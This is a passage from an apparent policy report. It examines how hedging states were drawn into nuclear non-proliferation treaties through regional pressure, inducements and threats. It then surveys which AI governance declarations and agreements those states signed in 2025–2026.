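Mathy (2023), in *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?*, tested whether neighbours also push each other to join. He graded 197 states by whether they had ratified, signed, only voted for the text or done nothing. Using 14 regional groups, he measured regional pressure as the share of a state's fellow members that had signed or acceded before the treaty took effect. States consistently committed when that share was high, they already belonged to a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and they neither owned nuclear weapons nor relied on an ally's. Of the 83 states that met all three conditions, 70 had signed or ratified. A separate statistical test on ratification alone also found a significant effect of regional pressure. Having a local campaign group made no detectable difference.

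The result fits ASEAN, but it doesn't show that pressure caused states to join, because neighbours often share interests that would lead them to join anyway. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand all signed on 20 September 2017, the day the treaty opened for signature, so it is hard to tell which of them pressed the others.

Singapore abstained even though all its ASEAN partners voted for the treaty, partly because the negotiators rejected its proposal to let each state decide whether to allow transit, as the regional zone does. Singapore has allowed the United States to use its naval facilities under a 2005 agreement. Mathy concludes that security concerns override regional pressure, but admits that his measure of those concerns did not capture Singapore's because it counted only states with nuclear weapons or a nuclear guarantee. If AI computing were as important to a country's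 security as U.S. port access is to Singapore's, ASEAN solidarity would probably not bring that country into an AI treaty.

### Four methods of dilution

| Method | Clearest case | What the government keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and do not ratify | Malaysia and the Additional Protocol | Control over inspectors' access |
| Ratify and do not legislate | Indonesia and the chemical weapons ban, 1998–2008 | Freedom from policing its own companies |
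| Regionalise | The Southeast Asian zone | Choice over port visits, and no regional inspectors |
| Back a rival text | Malaysia and the prohibition treaty | Credit for disarmament without wider inspection |

Resolution 1540 is a clearer example of the second method, because the duty to legislate bound every state at once and several took more than a decade to act on it. For AI, missing laws would probably do the most damage, because private companies run the data centres. A government without legal powers over them could join an agreement in good faith and have nothing to report.

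Backing a rival text dilutes a rule only where that text replaces something stricter. This happened with Malaysia but not with Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines, which already had the Additional Protocol in force when they ratified the prohibition treaty.

Regional versions have the best record of the four. The Southeast Asian zone added a ban on hosting nuclear weapons, and the Brazilian–Argentine agency let two rivals inspect each other's plants. Both arrangements supplemented the IAEA's global safeguards and did not have to replace them.

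## Which inducements worked?

Governments could delay or dilute these commitments, and the sponsors tried to limit this with benefits and threats. Access to reactors, fuel and credit persuaded more governments than security promises or technical aid did, especially when a government's main suppliers all set the same condition.

### Gibbons's theory

Gibbons (2022) argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* that most states accept nuclear agreements because the United States has spent decades persuading them to. She says the effort this takes depends on a state's "embeddedness" in the US-led order, meaning how closely its preferences and values match American ones. She classes states as highly, moderately or weakly embedded, or as antagonistic.

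American officials choose among four tools. Low-cost diplomacy means routine messages from embassies or at the United Nations. High-cost diplomacy means direct requests between national leaders, which use up time and goodwill. Positive inducements are benefits, such as help with civilian nuclear power. Coercion covers threats to withdraw aid and, at the extreme, to use force.

The theory predicts that highly embedded states join fairly quickly after diplomacy that takes little effort. Moderately and weakly embedded states hold out for a personal appeal from the White House or a material benefit. Antagonistic states face coercion, which often fails. The president's interest also matters, and Gibbons thinks a strong request from Nixon might have led Indonesia to ratify before 1979.

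Gibbons tests her theory against explanations based on security, fairness and domestic politics, and finds that none of them accounts for her cases as well. She also finds little evidence that the nuclear powers' promises to disarm brought in more members. This is surprising, because governments complained about disarmament at almost every stage, but a government can sincerely object and still sign for other reasons.

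### How well the theory fits

Gibbons examines eleven cases. Nine are decisions by Japan, Indonesia and Egypt on joining the NPT, extending it in 1995 and accepting the Additional Protocol. The other two are Cuba's accession and South Africa's role in the 1995 extension. In *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), a set of scholarly reviews of her book with her reply, the political scientist Tom Sauer counts seven successes for American influence and three failures: Indonesia and Egypt in 1995, and Egypt's refusal of the Protocol. He disputes the case of Cuba.

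Seven out of eleven is a high proportion, but Gibbons chose her countries to cover a range of relations with Washington, so it may not hold elsewhere. Michal Onderco, another reviewer, notes that she relies mainly on American archives and often lacks the other government's perspective. American diplomats had an obvious reason to credit their own work, so these archives may overstate its effect.

Nicholas Miller, a third reviewer, objects that the book calls coercion rare while describing a good deal of it. Japan and Egypt, for example, faced threats despite being on good terms with Washington. Gibbons largely concedes the point and now suggests distinguishing private coercion from public coercion, which is reserved for weakly embedded and antagonistic states. This matters for hedging states because a government can give way to a private threat without appearing to take sides.

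Some countries fit this pattern badly. A 2023 review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* points out that Israel, a highly embedded state, never joined the NPT, and that American threats to withdraw military support probably helped to bring in South Korea, a valued ally. Israel is a weaker counterexample than it looks because, according to the historian Avner Cohen, whom Sauer cites, Nixon agreed in 1969 to stop pressing it to sign.

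The theory also explains little about timing in Southeast Asia, where US allies were often slower than their neighbours. Gibbons could attribute slow NPT ratifications to Nixon not pressing hard for them, but the Philippines and Thailand were slow to accept the Additional Protocol too, even though Washington promoted it worldwide. Defining embeddedness by shared preferences also risks circularity, since a government that already agrees with Washington about nuclear weapons needs little persuading.

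### Cuba, 2002

Cuba is the only antagonistic state among Gibbons's cases. Even the Soviet Union, its patron, would not take responsibility for Cuba's participation, which the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said in 1967 did not concern Moscow.

In May 2002 John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused Cuba of having a biological weapons programme, without substantiating the claim. The United States was meanwhile threatening Iraq over its alleged weapons of mass destruction. In September Cuba announced that it would join the NPT. It ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which makes Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, on 23 October and acceded to the NPT on 4 November.

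Gibbons concludes that the threat brought Cuba in. Shaw observes that theories based on security would instead predict that a threatened government would want a bomb, as North Korea's did. Cuba's ambassador in Moscow, Carlos Palmarola, said that accession showed his country's "political will" to support arms control. He also complained that hostile American policy might extend to an invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cuba Accedes to NPT, Joins Tlatelolco* (2002). That complaint fits Gibbons's account, although Cuban officials had been warning of an invasion for forty years.

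Sauer replies that one of her own sources gives another motive, that Cuba was short of energy and wanted to explore nuclear power. He adds that an American scientific delegation found no biological weapons programme that October, so the Cuban government presumably knew the accusation was baseless. He admits that this is limited comfort, because flawed evidence did not stop the United States from invading Iraq.

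The better objection is that Cuba had started before Bolton's speech. It signed the Tlatelolco treaty in 1995 and an Additional Protocol in 1999, when nobody was threatening it over biological weapons. The speech may have hurried the last step, but it could not have caused the earlier signatures.

### A different price for each state

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, uses a formal model to explain why the superpowers combined one treaty for everybody with private deals for some. He starts with two rival states, each deciding whether to build nuclear weapons at a cost of *c*. A state that arms alone gains influence worth *z*, and its unarmed rival loses the same amount. If both arm, each has only spent *c*, and if neither does, both get zero. So *z* measures how intense the rivalry is.

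The superpowers offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out, with a further penalty for cheating. Suppose a state expects its rival to stay out and arm. Joining gives it *a* − *z*, and staying out and arming gives it −*c* − *d*. It therefore joins if

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

The condition is the same if the rival joins. The reward and the penalty together must cover the amount by which the rivalry makes a bomb worth more than it costs. If the cost *c* is 6, a state with a rivalry of 7 needs inducements worth 1, and a state with a rivalry of 10 needs 4.

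If every state got the same offer, one large enough to win over a state that gives up a lot by joining would be more than a state that gives up little needs. Private deals avoid this waste, but each has to be negotiated separately. In Verdier's model, the superpowers do best to let the treaty alone attract the states that give up little, add private benefits or threats for those in the middle, and exclude and punish the rest. He puts Mexico, Senegal and Morocco in the first group, South Korea and Taiwan in the second, and India, Israel and Pakistan in the third. In NPT membership data, he finds the relation that the model implies between what a state gives up, the private incentives it received and its decision to join.

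Brazil and Argentina are also in his third group, yet both joined in the 1990s. By then they had opened their plants to each other's inspectors, so *z* had fallen. Ending a rivalry can encourage states to join as much as a large inducement can, although suppliers cannot offer it on demand.

Verdier assumes that everyone knows each state's costs, but a hedging government has good reason to exaggerate its own. Indonesia's nine-year delay might have reflected deep security worries or a wish for larger inducements, and an outsider offering them would have struggled to tell which.

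### What the statistical studies find

Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, groups scholars' explanations into five types: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty, and domestic politics. He thinks several causes usually operate together and that research cannot yet establish which matters most. Statistical studies support some of these explanations better than others.

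*Leaders and Laggards*, a working paper by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, is one of the earliest studies of NPT membership, and considers a state's alliances, military disputes, industrial development and energy needs. Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, reports that this paper and later ones found that states allied with the United States or the Soviet Union were more likely to ratify, and states involved in military disputes were less likely. Both results fit Verdier's model, since a state with such an ally has less need of its own bomb and a state in conflict has more. Neither is much evidence about states that hedge, which by definition avoid relying on one protector.

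Karlas doubts that the alliance result extends to other weapons. He studied three treaties on conventional arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm: the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, which 125 of 197 eligible states had joined when he wrote, the 1997 landmine ban (164) and the 2008 cluster munitions ban (110). He used survival analysis, which estimates how various factors speed up or slow down ratification and can include states that have not yet ratified. Democracies and states in regions where many others had ratified were more likely to ratify, while an insecure neighbourhood impeded or delayed ratification.

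In a 2009 working paper on nuclear-weapon-free zones, Matthew Fuhrmann and Xiaojun Li also found that the spread of norms within a region helps to explain ratification. As with Mathy's result on the prohibition treaty, neighbours' shared interests could also explain the pattern.

*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (2024) is the study most relevant to drafting an agreement. It covers ratification from 1976 to 2020. States were slower to join treaties that bound their members strictly, but faster to join those that defined members' duties precisely and those that gave authority to a third party, such as an inspectorate or a tribunal. Rivalry with another state slowed ratification, and there was only weak statistical evidence that alliances sped it up.

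The result on delegation is encouraging for supporters of inspections. A government may find a treaty easier to accept when it knows exactly what inspectors can ask for and expects them to check its rivals as well. The chemical weapons ban is such a treaty. But few multilateral disarmament treaties date from those years, so the finding rests on comparing a few treaties that also differ in subject and sponsors. A precise treaty might instead attract members quickly because it covers a weapon few governments want.

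### States that never wanted the weapon

That last possibility is an example of selection. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that a clean test would assign countries to the treaty at random and compare the results. In practice, governments choose whether to join, and those with no interest in nuclear weapons join readily. If such a state received a reactor the same year, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute its decision to join to the reactor.

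Selection can also make an effective inducement look ineffective. Suppliers offer the most to the governments that are hardest to persuade, so large offers will often accompany refusals. Threats that work leave no trace in trade data, as O'Mahoney argued.

Because states choose which agreements to join, Kaplow (2015) treats membership as evidence of what a state already prefers. Joining several agreements that impose different burdens reveals much more than a single signature. On this view, a sponsor could have learned more about Malaysia from its combined record on the test ban, the Additional Protocol and export controls than from its quick ratification of the NPT.

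Because of selection effects, the most convincing evidence comes from governments whose private records show what they wanted before an offer or threat and what changed afterwards. Timing alone can be misleading. Several historians credit American pressure after India's 1974 test with bringing West Germany and the Netherlands into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but O'Mahoney points out that both countries' parliaments had approved ratification before the test.

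### Reactors, fuel and credit

Italy is probably the best-documented case of an inducement working. After the 1973 oil crisis, its state power company wanted American finance for four nuclear plants, and US officials warned that Congress might obstruct credit and nuclear cooperation if Italy stayed outside the NPT. Italy's European partners had negotiated a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA that would apply only to NPT parties. Italy asked them to waive that restriction so that it could meet its suppliers' inspection rules without joining the treaty. They refused, and Italy ratified.

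Japan's nuclear industry came to support ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty for similar reasons. When the main exporting countries met in London in November 1975, Japanese companies took it as a sign that suppliers were tightening their rules together, and became convinced that future supplies depended on ratification. If only the United States had threatened them, they might have bought from other countries. Canada's conditions were even more explicit, which shows that a middle power can also impose terms if it controls something scarce.

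The United States now puts many of its conditions into nuclear cooperation agreements, often called 123 agreements after the section of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act that requires them. These agreements set the legal terms under which companies may later export reactors and fuel, including safeguards and limits on enriching American-supplied material.

The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms. Its 2009 agreement legally bars it from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel at home, and it had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license exports. In return, it could buy four South Korean reactors that contained American components, and all four were running by 2024. The United States also promised not to give any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East better terms. The Emirati government had already decided to build power stations and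 not an enrichment plant, so it gave up little, but this is the clearest example of both sides keeping their commitments.

Vietnam got easier terms in its agreement with the United States, signed in May 2014 and in effect from that October. Vietnam said it intended to buy fuel on the international market but made no legally binding commitment to give up enrichment, which disappointed Americans who wanted the Emirati terms to become standard. Its Additional Protocol was already in force by then, but Vietnam had taken that step after choosing Russia and Japan to build its first plants. The Protocol was therefore probably part of a wider plan to look like a reliable customer, not solely a response to the American agreement.

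Vietnam shelved its planned nuclear power plants in 2016, mainly because of cost, and revived the plan only in late 2024. It kept the Additional Protocol in the meantime. That suited the IAEA, but another hedging government could conclude that it would still be bound by its obligations after losing the benefits that came with them.

### Technical aid and help with laws

The IAEA gives its members training, equipment and advice for cancer treatment, farming, water management and nuclear power. Developing countries value this programme highly, but it is a poor inducement to join the NPT, because IAEA members can take part without joining the treaty, as Pakistan and Israel do. Withholding aid from poor countries that stay out would strengthen the inducement but would probably lose the agency much of its goodwill. Some aid also teaches skills that a weapons programme could use.

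Help with drafting laws can speed up a government that has decided to join but lacks lawyers, such as Timor-Leste's. It cannot replace the decision to join. Years of foreign training have not led Malaysia to ratify its Protocol, and no case in Southeast Asia shows legal help changing a government's mind. But the help is cheap and nobody objects to it, so a sponsor has little reason to leave it out.

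### Security guarantees

Protection by a nuclear-armed ally has reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. Verdier contrasts Norway, which ruled out its own in the 1950s under NATO's protection, with neighbouring Sweden, which belonged to no alliance and kept a weapons programme until 1972. Hedging states cannot easily copy Norway, because accepting a great power's protection would mean giving up the distance they are trying to keep.

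They have instead asked for a binding promise that nuclear states will not attack or threaten them. Indonesia joined the NPT without one, and Open Nuclear Network's *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (2026) still lists unresolved protocols among the weaknesses of the nuclear-weapon-free zones.

Kazakhstan received political assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia in December 1994, after it had already acceded to the NPT that February. American mediation and money to remove the Soviet weapons probably mattered more. Ukraine received the same assurances, and any government now offered similar ones will know that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.

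### Threats

In the mid-1970s, the United States stopped South Korea from buying a French reprocessing plant that could have supplied plutonium for bombs. It combined a threat to end deliveries of fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction with a promise to keep its troops in South Korea. Verdier describes similar pressure on Taiwan. Both governments depended on the United States for protection and technology.

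Penalties imposed after the fact have done much worse. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan for testing nuclear weapons in 1998 and lifted most of the sanctions in 2001, when it wanted help in Afghanistan. Neither country joined the NPT. By 1998 both had paid for their weapons and felt they needed them against each other, so the sanctions would have had to outweigh a very high *z*. North Korea, under heavier sanctions for longer, has kept building nuclear weapons.

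### The exception for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek full civilian nuclear cooperation with India. American law and the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main association of nuclear exporters, blocked this cooperation. Since 1992 the group had required most buyers to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, and India would not do so because some of its plants made material for weapons.

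India offered to separate its civilian plants from its military ones. It classed 14 of its 22 reactors, including some still under construction, as civilian and agreed to open them to IAEA inspection by 2014. It also promised to sign an Additional Protocol for its civilian programme, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and follow the suppliers' export rules. Congress changed American law in 2006. The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement in August 2008, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted an exemption on 6 September, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for tighter conditions. The cooperation agreement took effect that December.

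Critics said the deal broke the spirit of the NPT, and some thought it broke the letter too, as Sauer notes in the Craig and colleagues roundtable. The treaty forbids helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make bombs, and they argued that imported uranium for power stations would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. Their stronger argument was that the deal was unfair. When members made the treaty permanent in 1995, they also agreed that new supply arrangements should require full safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from both conditions, which Egypt and Indonesia had accepted to gain access to the same trade.

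Defenders replied that India would never have joined as a non-nuclear state, so inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting a handful. They added that India had a much better export record than Pakistan, where A.Q. Khan had run his network. Three decades of isolation had slowed India's nuclear power programme without ending its weapons programme, and another decade seems unlikely to have worked.

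The effects have been smaller than either side expected. India now buys uranium from Kazakhstan, Russia and Canada, among others, but no American company has built a reactor there under the deal, largely because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to liability for accidents. No state left the NPT in protest. Brazil and Egypt refused the Additional Protocol, but both had resisted it before 2005. Pakistan demanded the same treatment and did not get it, although China agreed to build it two more reactors, saying an older contract covered them. China later blocked India's application to join the suppliers' group, arguing members should belong to the NPT.

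The damage seems to have been mainly to the suppliers' rule, and it came late. By 2008 only India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were outside the NPT or had renounced it, so the rule had few governments left to influence. A new treaty would be far more vulnerable, because if its sponsors gave a valued partner the benefits of membership in the early years without requiring it to join, every government still deciding would have a reason to wait for a similar offer.

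### The inducements ranked

The table runs roughly from the best-supported successes to the weakest.

| Inducement | Case | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making fuel, reactors and credit depend on joining | Italy, Japan and South Korea, 1974–76 | All three ratified the NPT | Strong, from officials' private records, but all were US allies |
| Threatening to cut supplies while promising protection | South Korea, mid-1970s | It dropped the reprocessing plant | Strong, but the country depended on American troops |
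| Cooperation agreement with strict conditions | United Arab Emirates, 2009 | It renounced enrichment, accepted the Protocol and got its reactors | Fairly strong, though it had little wish to enrich |
| Prospect of reactors | Egypt, 1981 | It ratified the NPT, then cancelled the plant | Moderate, because diplomacy over Israel also played a part |
| Cooperation agreement with looser conditions | Vietnam, 2012–14 | The Protocol came first and survived the shelving of the plants | Moderate to weak, because Vietnam was also courting Russia and Japan |
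| Threat of attack | Cuba, 2002 | It joined the NPT and the regional zone | Weak, because it had begun to join in 1995 |
| Help with laws and training | Malaysia, since 2005 | New law, no Protocol | Weak as a reason to join, better as a way to speed up the willing |
| Security assurances | Kazakhstan, 1994 | It acceded ten months before receiving them | Weak |
| IAEA technical aid | Pakistan and Israel | Both take part without joining the NPT | No clear case of success |
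| Sanctions after a nuclear test | India and Pakistan, 1998 | Neither joined the NPT | Strong evidence of failure |

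## What have hedging states signed on AI so far?

Governments that took years to admit nuclear inspectors have signed AI texts much faster, mostly because the texts require little of them. Between December 2025 and November 2026, hedging states could join at least seven AI instruments, depending on their region and who invited them. Two are treaties, and neither is known to let outsiders check what happens inside a data centre.

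### The seven instruments

In the table below, "binding" means the instrument creates legal duties between states. "Verification" means the instrument gives someone a way to check whether a government or developer is keeping its commitments.

| Instrument | Date | Sponsor | Binding? | Verification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration on AI supply chains | From December 2025 | United States | No | None reported |
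| A Coruña declaration on military AI | February 2026 | Spain | No | None reported |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | India | No | No |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 16 July 2026 | China | Yes, as the charter of an organisation | None reported |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Finland and Norway | No | Suggests exploring an institution that could enable it |
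| Paris declaration | 9 November 2026 | France | No | Outside evaluation of models, no inspection of states |
| ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) | 14 November 2026 | ASEAN | Yes | None reported for AI |

The next table shows which of these the six main Southeast Asian cases, Laos and the eight comparison states have joined. It omits the Paris declaration because none of these states signed it.

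| State | New Delhi | A Coruña | Pax Silica | WAICO | Call | DEFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Malaysia | – | – | – | ? | – | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | – | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Thailand | – | – | – | ? | – | Yes |
| Vietnam | – | – | – | ? | – | Yes |
| Laos | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| India | Yes | – | Yes | ? | – | n/a |
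| Brazil | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | n/a |
| South Africa | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | n/a |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | n/a |
| Egypt | Yes | – | – | ? | – | n/a |
| Türkiye | – | Yes | – | ? | Yes | n/a |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | – | – | ? | – | n/a |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | – | Yes | ? | Yes | n/a |

The Pax Silica column shows the 24 signatories as of June 2026. It combines the members listed in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) with the new partners listed in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). One more had signed by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The question marks are there because press accounts name only 12 of WAICO's 29 founders.

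### Two declarations in February

The New Delhi declaration came out of the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The United States, China and Russia endorsed it. So did Israel, Iran and Egypt, even though Egypt has refused the chemical weapons ban and the Additional Protocol because of Israel.

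The wording of the text explains why so many governments could agree to it. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in six of its seven themed sections the endorsers only "take note of" a platform, a set of principles or a similar document that no state has to use. On safety, they recognise voluntary, industry-led measures and a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. Six states in the table are not on the list of endorsers, including Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. They would have given up nothing by endorsing, so their absence probably has more to do with attendance or paperwork than with an objection.

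Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore also co-chaired working groups at the summit, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Southeast Asian Countries Advance International AI Collaboration and Adoption* (2026). For Indonesia and India, the New Delhi declaration was a step back from the statement both signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, in which 27 countries and the EU undertook to work on thresholds for severe risks from frontier models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* found the Seoul statement short on specifics, but it dealt directly with dangerous capabilities, which the declaration barely addresses.

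The A Coruña declaration concerns the responsible use of AI by armed forces. The copy published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), lists 45 endorsers, including Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore and Türkiye. The United States and China did not endorse it, nor did India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam or Brazil. States that buy weapons from rival powers may have their own reasons to avoid statements on military AI, so this list is weak evidence of their attitudes to rules for civilian models.

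### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to chips. Simanjuntak (2026) notes that its stated purpose is to reduce "coercive dependencies" and that the implied source of coercion is China. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, and Singapore was the only one from Southeast Asia. India followed in February, the Philippines in April and Kazakhstan in June.

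Two days after the Pax Silica summit, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information called the declaration Singapore had signed "non-binding" (*MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). Simanjuntak regards the signature as an easy way for Singapore to stay on good terms with both great powers. In a 2026 survey by ISEAS, a Singapore research institute, 66.3% of Singaporean respondents said they would choose China over the United States if forced to, up from 47.1% a year earlier. The Philippines had more to gain, because its membership came with a 4,000-acre industrial zone on Luzon. The zone drew protests in Manila in June.

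Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia have signed separate binding trade agreements with the United States that include terms on critical minerals. In Simanjuntak's view, such deals bring much of the same investment and market access as Pax Silica without visible alignment. That explanation fits Indonesia, which signed in February 2026, better than Malaysia and Cambodia, which signed in October 2025, two months before Pax Silica existed. All three deals still show that hedging governments will accept binding duties towards a great power in return for market access.

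Pax Silica has since produced two further texts. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories said they aimed for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and did not mention outside testing or verification. Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE signed it, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Three months later, the foreign ministers of the UAE and Bahrain backed mandatory testing of frontier models in the Finnish-Norwegian call. The two positions are compatible on paper, because the June statement also favours "secure and trusted" AI.

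The second text, the San Francisco Declaration, followed in November and aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. Its ten signatories include India, Singapore, the UAE and Qatar, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

This is also where hedging states have come closest to practical verification. In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, proposed a system that would continuously show where American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The UAE then proposed a similar platform for all of Pax Silica. Tanner and colleagues report that the US State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system that tracks the origin of chip and mineral shipments, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Under both schemes, the country that sells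 the technology would check its customers, who would have no way to check American developers. The UAE's offer suggests that a state will open its data centres to some monitoring in exchange for chips, but it does not show that the UAE would accept multilateral inspectors.

Pax Silica membership has not guaranteed access either. In June 2026, the United States suddenly restricted foreign use of two of Anthropic's most advanced models, with no exemption for members. It later reversed the decision, and India asked for an assurance that such a restriction would not happen again.

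### The Shanghai organisation

China's premier proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. No country had formally announced membership before then. The known founders include Indonesia, Laos, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brazil and South Africa also signed. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports 10 African and 12 Asian signatories.

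Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO will be an intergovernmental organisation with international legal personality, meaning it can hold its own rights and duties under international law. Its founding text therefore has to be a treaty. But its reported aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and no account mentions limits on models or a right to inspect. Joining probably commits a government to take part in a new body, and perhaps to help pay for it, but not to change anything about the AI on its territory.

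Antara News' *Indonesia joins China-initiated global AI cooperation body* (2026) reports that President Prabowo Subianto gave the order to join WAICO at a cabinet meeting on 13 July, and that Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed three days later. Airlangga said that Indonesia needed to be "directly involved" in global AI governance and wanted to help narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI. Twenty years earlier, Indonesia had turned down the Proliferation Security Initiative partly because a few like-minded countries had written its principles. In WAICO, by contrast, Indonesia is a founding member. The UN Secretary-General also attended the signing, which made the body easier to present as part of the UN's work.

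### The call for control of frontier models

Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched their call on 21 September 2026, during the opening weeks of the UN General Assembly. It makes three requests, addressed to companies, governments and UN member states. It asks that companies accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and that independent evaluators have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, report serious safety incidents to one another and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

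*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, mentions verification only in its third request. There, the leaders ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification", and to convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A government could meet this request by attending a conference. The leaders do not say who would verify what, or whether inspectors would visit data centres. The word "binding" does not appear in the call, although some press reports described it as seeking binding international oversight.

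Even so, this is the most that any hedging state has endorsed. Singapore, Kazakhstan and South Africa signed at launch through their heads of state or government, and Türkiye and the UAE through their foreign ministers. Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand, the Philippines, India and Brazil did not sign at launch.

The official list has 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, although one early press count gave 21 countries. The call is open to other leaders, but none of the seven absent states is publicly known to have joined since or to have criticised it. Finland and Norway may have approached some governments earlier than others, and a foreign ministry that first saw the text in September would have had little time to get it approved at home. If the seven were still absent at the end of 2027, that would be better evidence of reluctance.

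The Paris declaration came seven weeks later and built on the call. It is more specific about what developers will do, including disclosing known risks and being able to shut down models in training or in internal use. It includes support for independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, but the official text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each.

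Of the nine governments, only Bahrain and Sierra Leone are outside the group of rich democracies. None of the five hedging states that had backed the Finnish-Norwegian call signed in Paris. The list of signatories doesn't show whether they were unwilling to commit further or were absent from the signing, which took place at a meeting of leaders and chief executives.

### Singapore's idea of a convention

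Singapore has gone further than its neighbours in saying what kind of agreement it might support. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should consider every possibility, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards (Garekar, 2026). The article's headline, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, overstates the speech. Balakrishnan raised the convention as one option and offered no draft.

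A framework convention would let Singapore see which protocols the United States and China accepted before it took on detailed duties itself. Balakrishnan also wanted all states to have a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models or the most money. He called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

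Balakrishnan said that the world might also need a new institution, and named the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA as models. He cited the IAEA as a body that sets common technical standards. People usually cite it for its inspectors, but in Garekar's report he says nothing about inspection. Even if Singapore wants standards and testing, it may hesitate to allow foreign officials into its data centres.

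But he said "it is too late to call for a halt," citing the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies with frontier models stand to make. Singapore would therefore be unlikely to help found a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which would ban training runs above a fixed ceiling. It is much more likely to join one that requires testing and incident reports. Its position could change if the great powers agreed to a pause, because the argument that a halt is too late rests on their refusal to stop.

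### Other governments on binding rules

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, similarly stressed the need for a common international legal framework for AI in the same General Assembly session. This suggests binding rules, although Garekar's brief account does not specify which duties Erdoğan had in mind.

Indonesia's public statements are mainly about its place in AI governance and its access to the technology. Airlangga spoke of safe, trustworthy and ethical AI but did not say which obligations Indonesia would accept. Malaysia, India and Brazil do not appear to have stated officially whether they would accept binding international rules on frontier models, so their positions have to be inferred from their actions.

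India prefers voluntary rules at home as well as abroad. Its government published guidelines in November 2025 that rely on existing laws, and it sees no need for a separate AI law for now. The summit India hosted produced a text that repeatedly says it creates no obligations. That preference could change if an agreement offered India equal status, as the chemical weapons ban did. Malaysia already requires permits to export American AI chips, so it has accepted legal controls on the hardware, though under its own law. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 to regulate AI according to risk, which at least shows that many Brazilian politicians do not object to regulation in principle.

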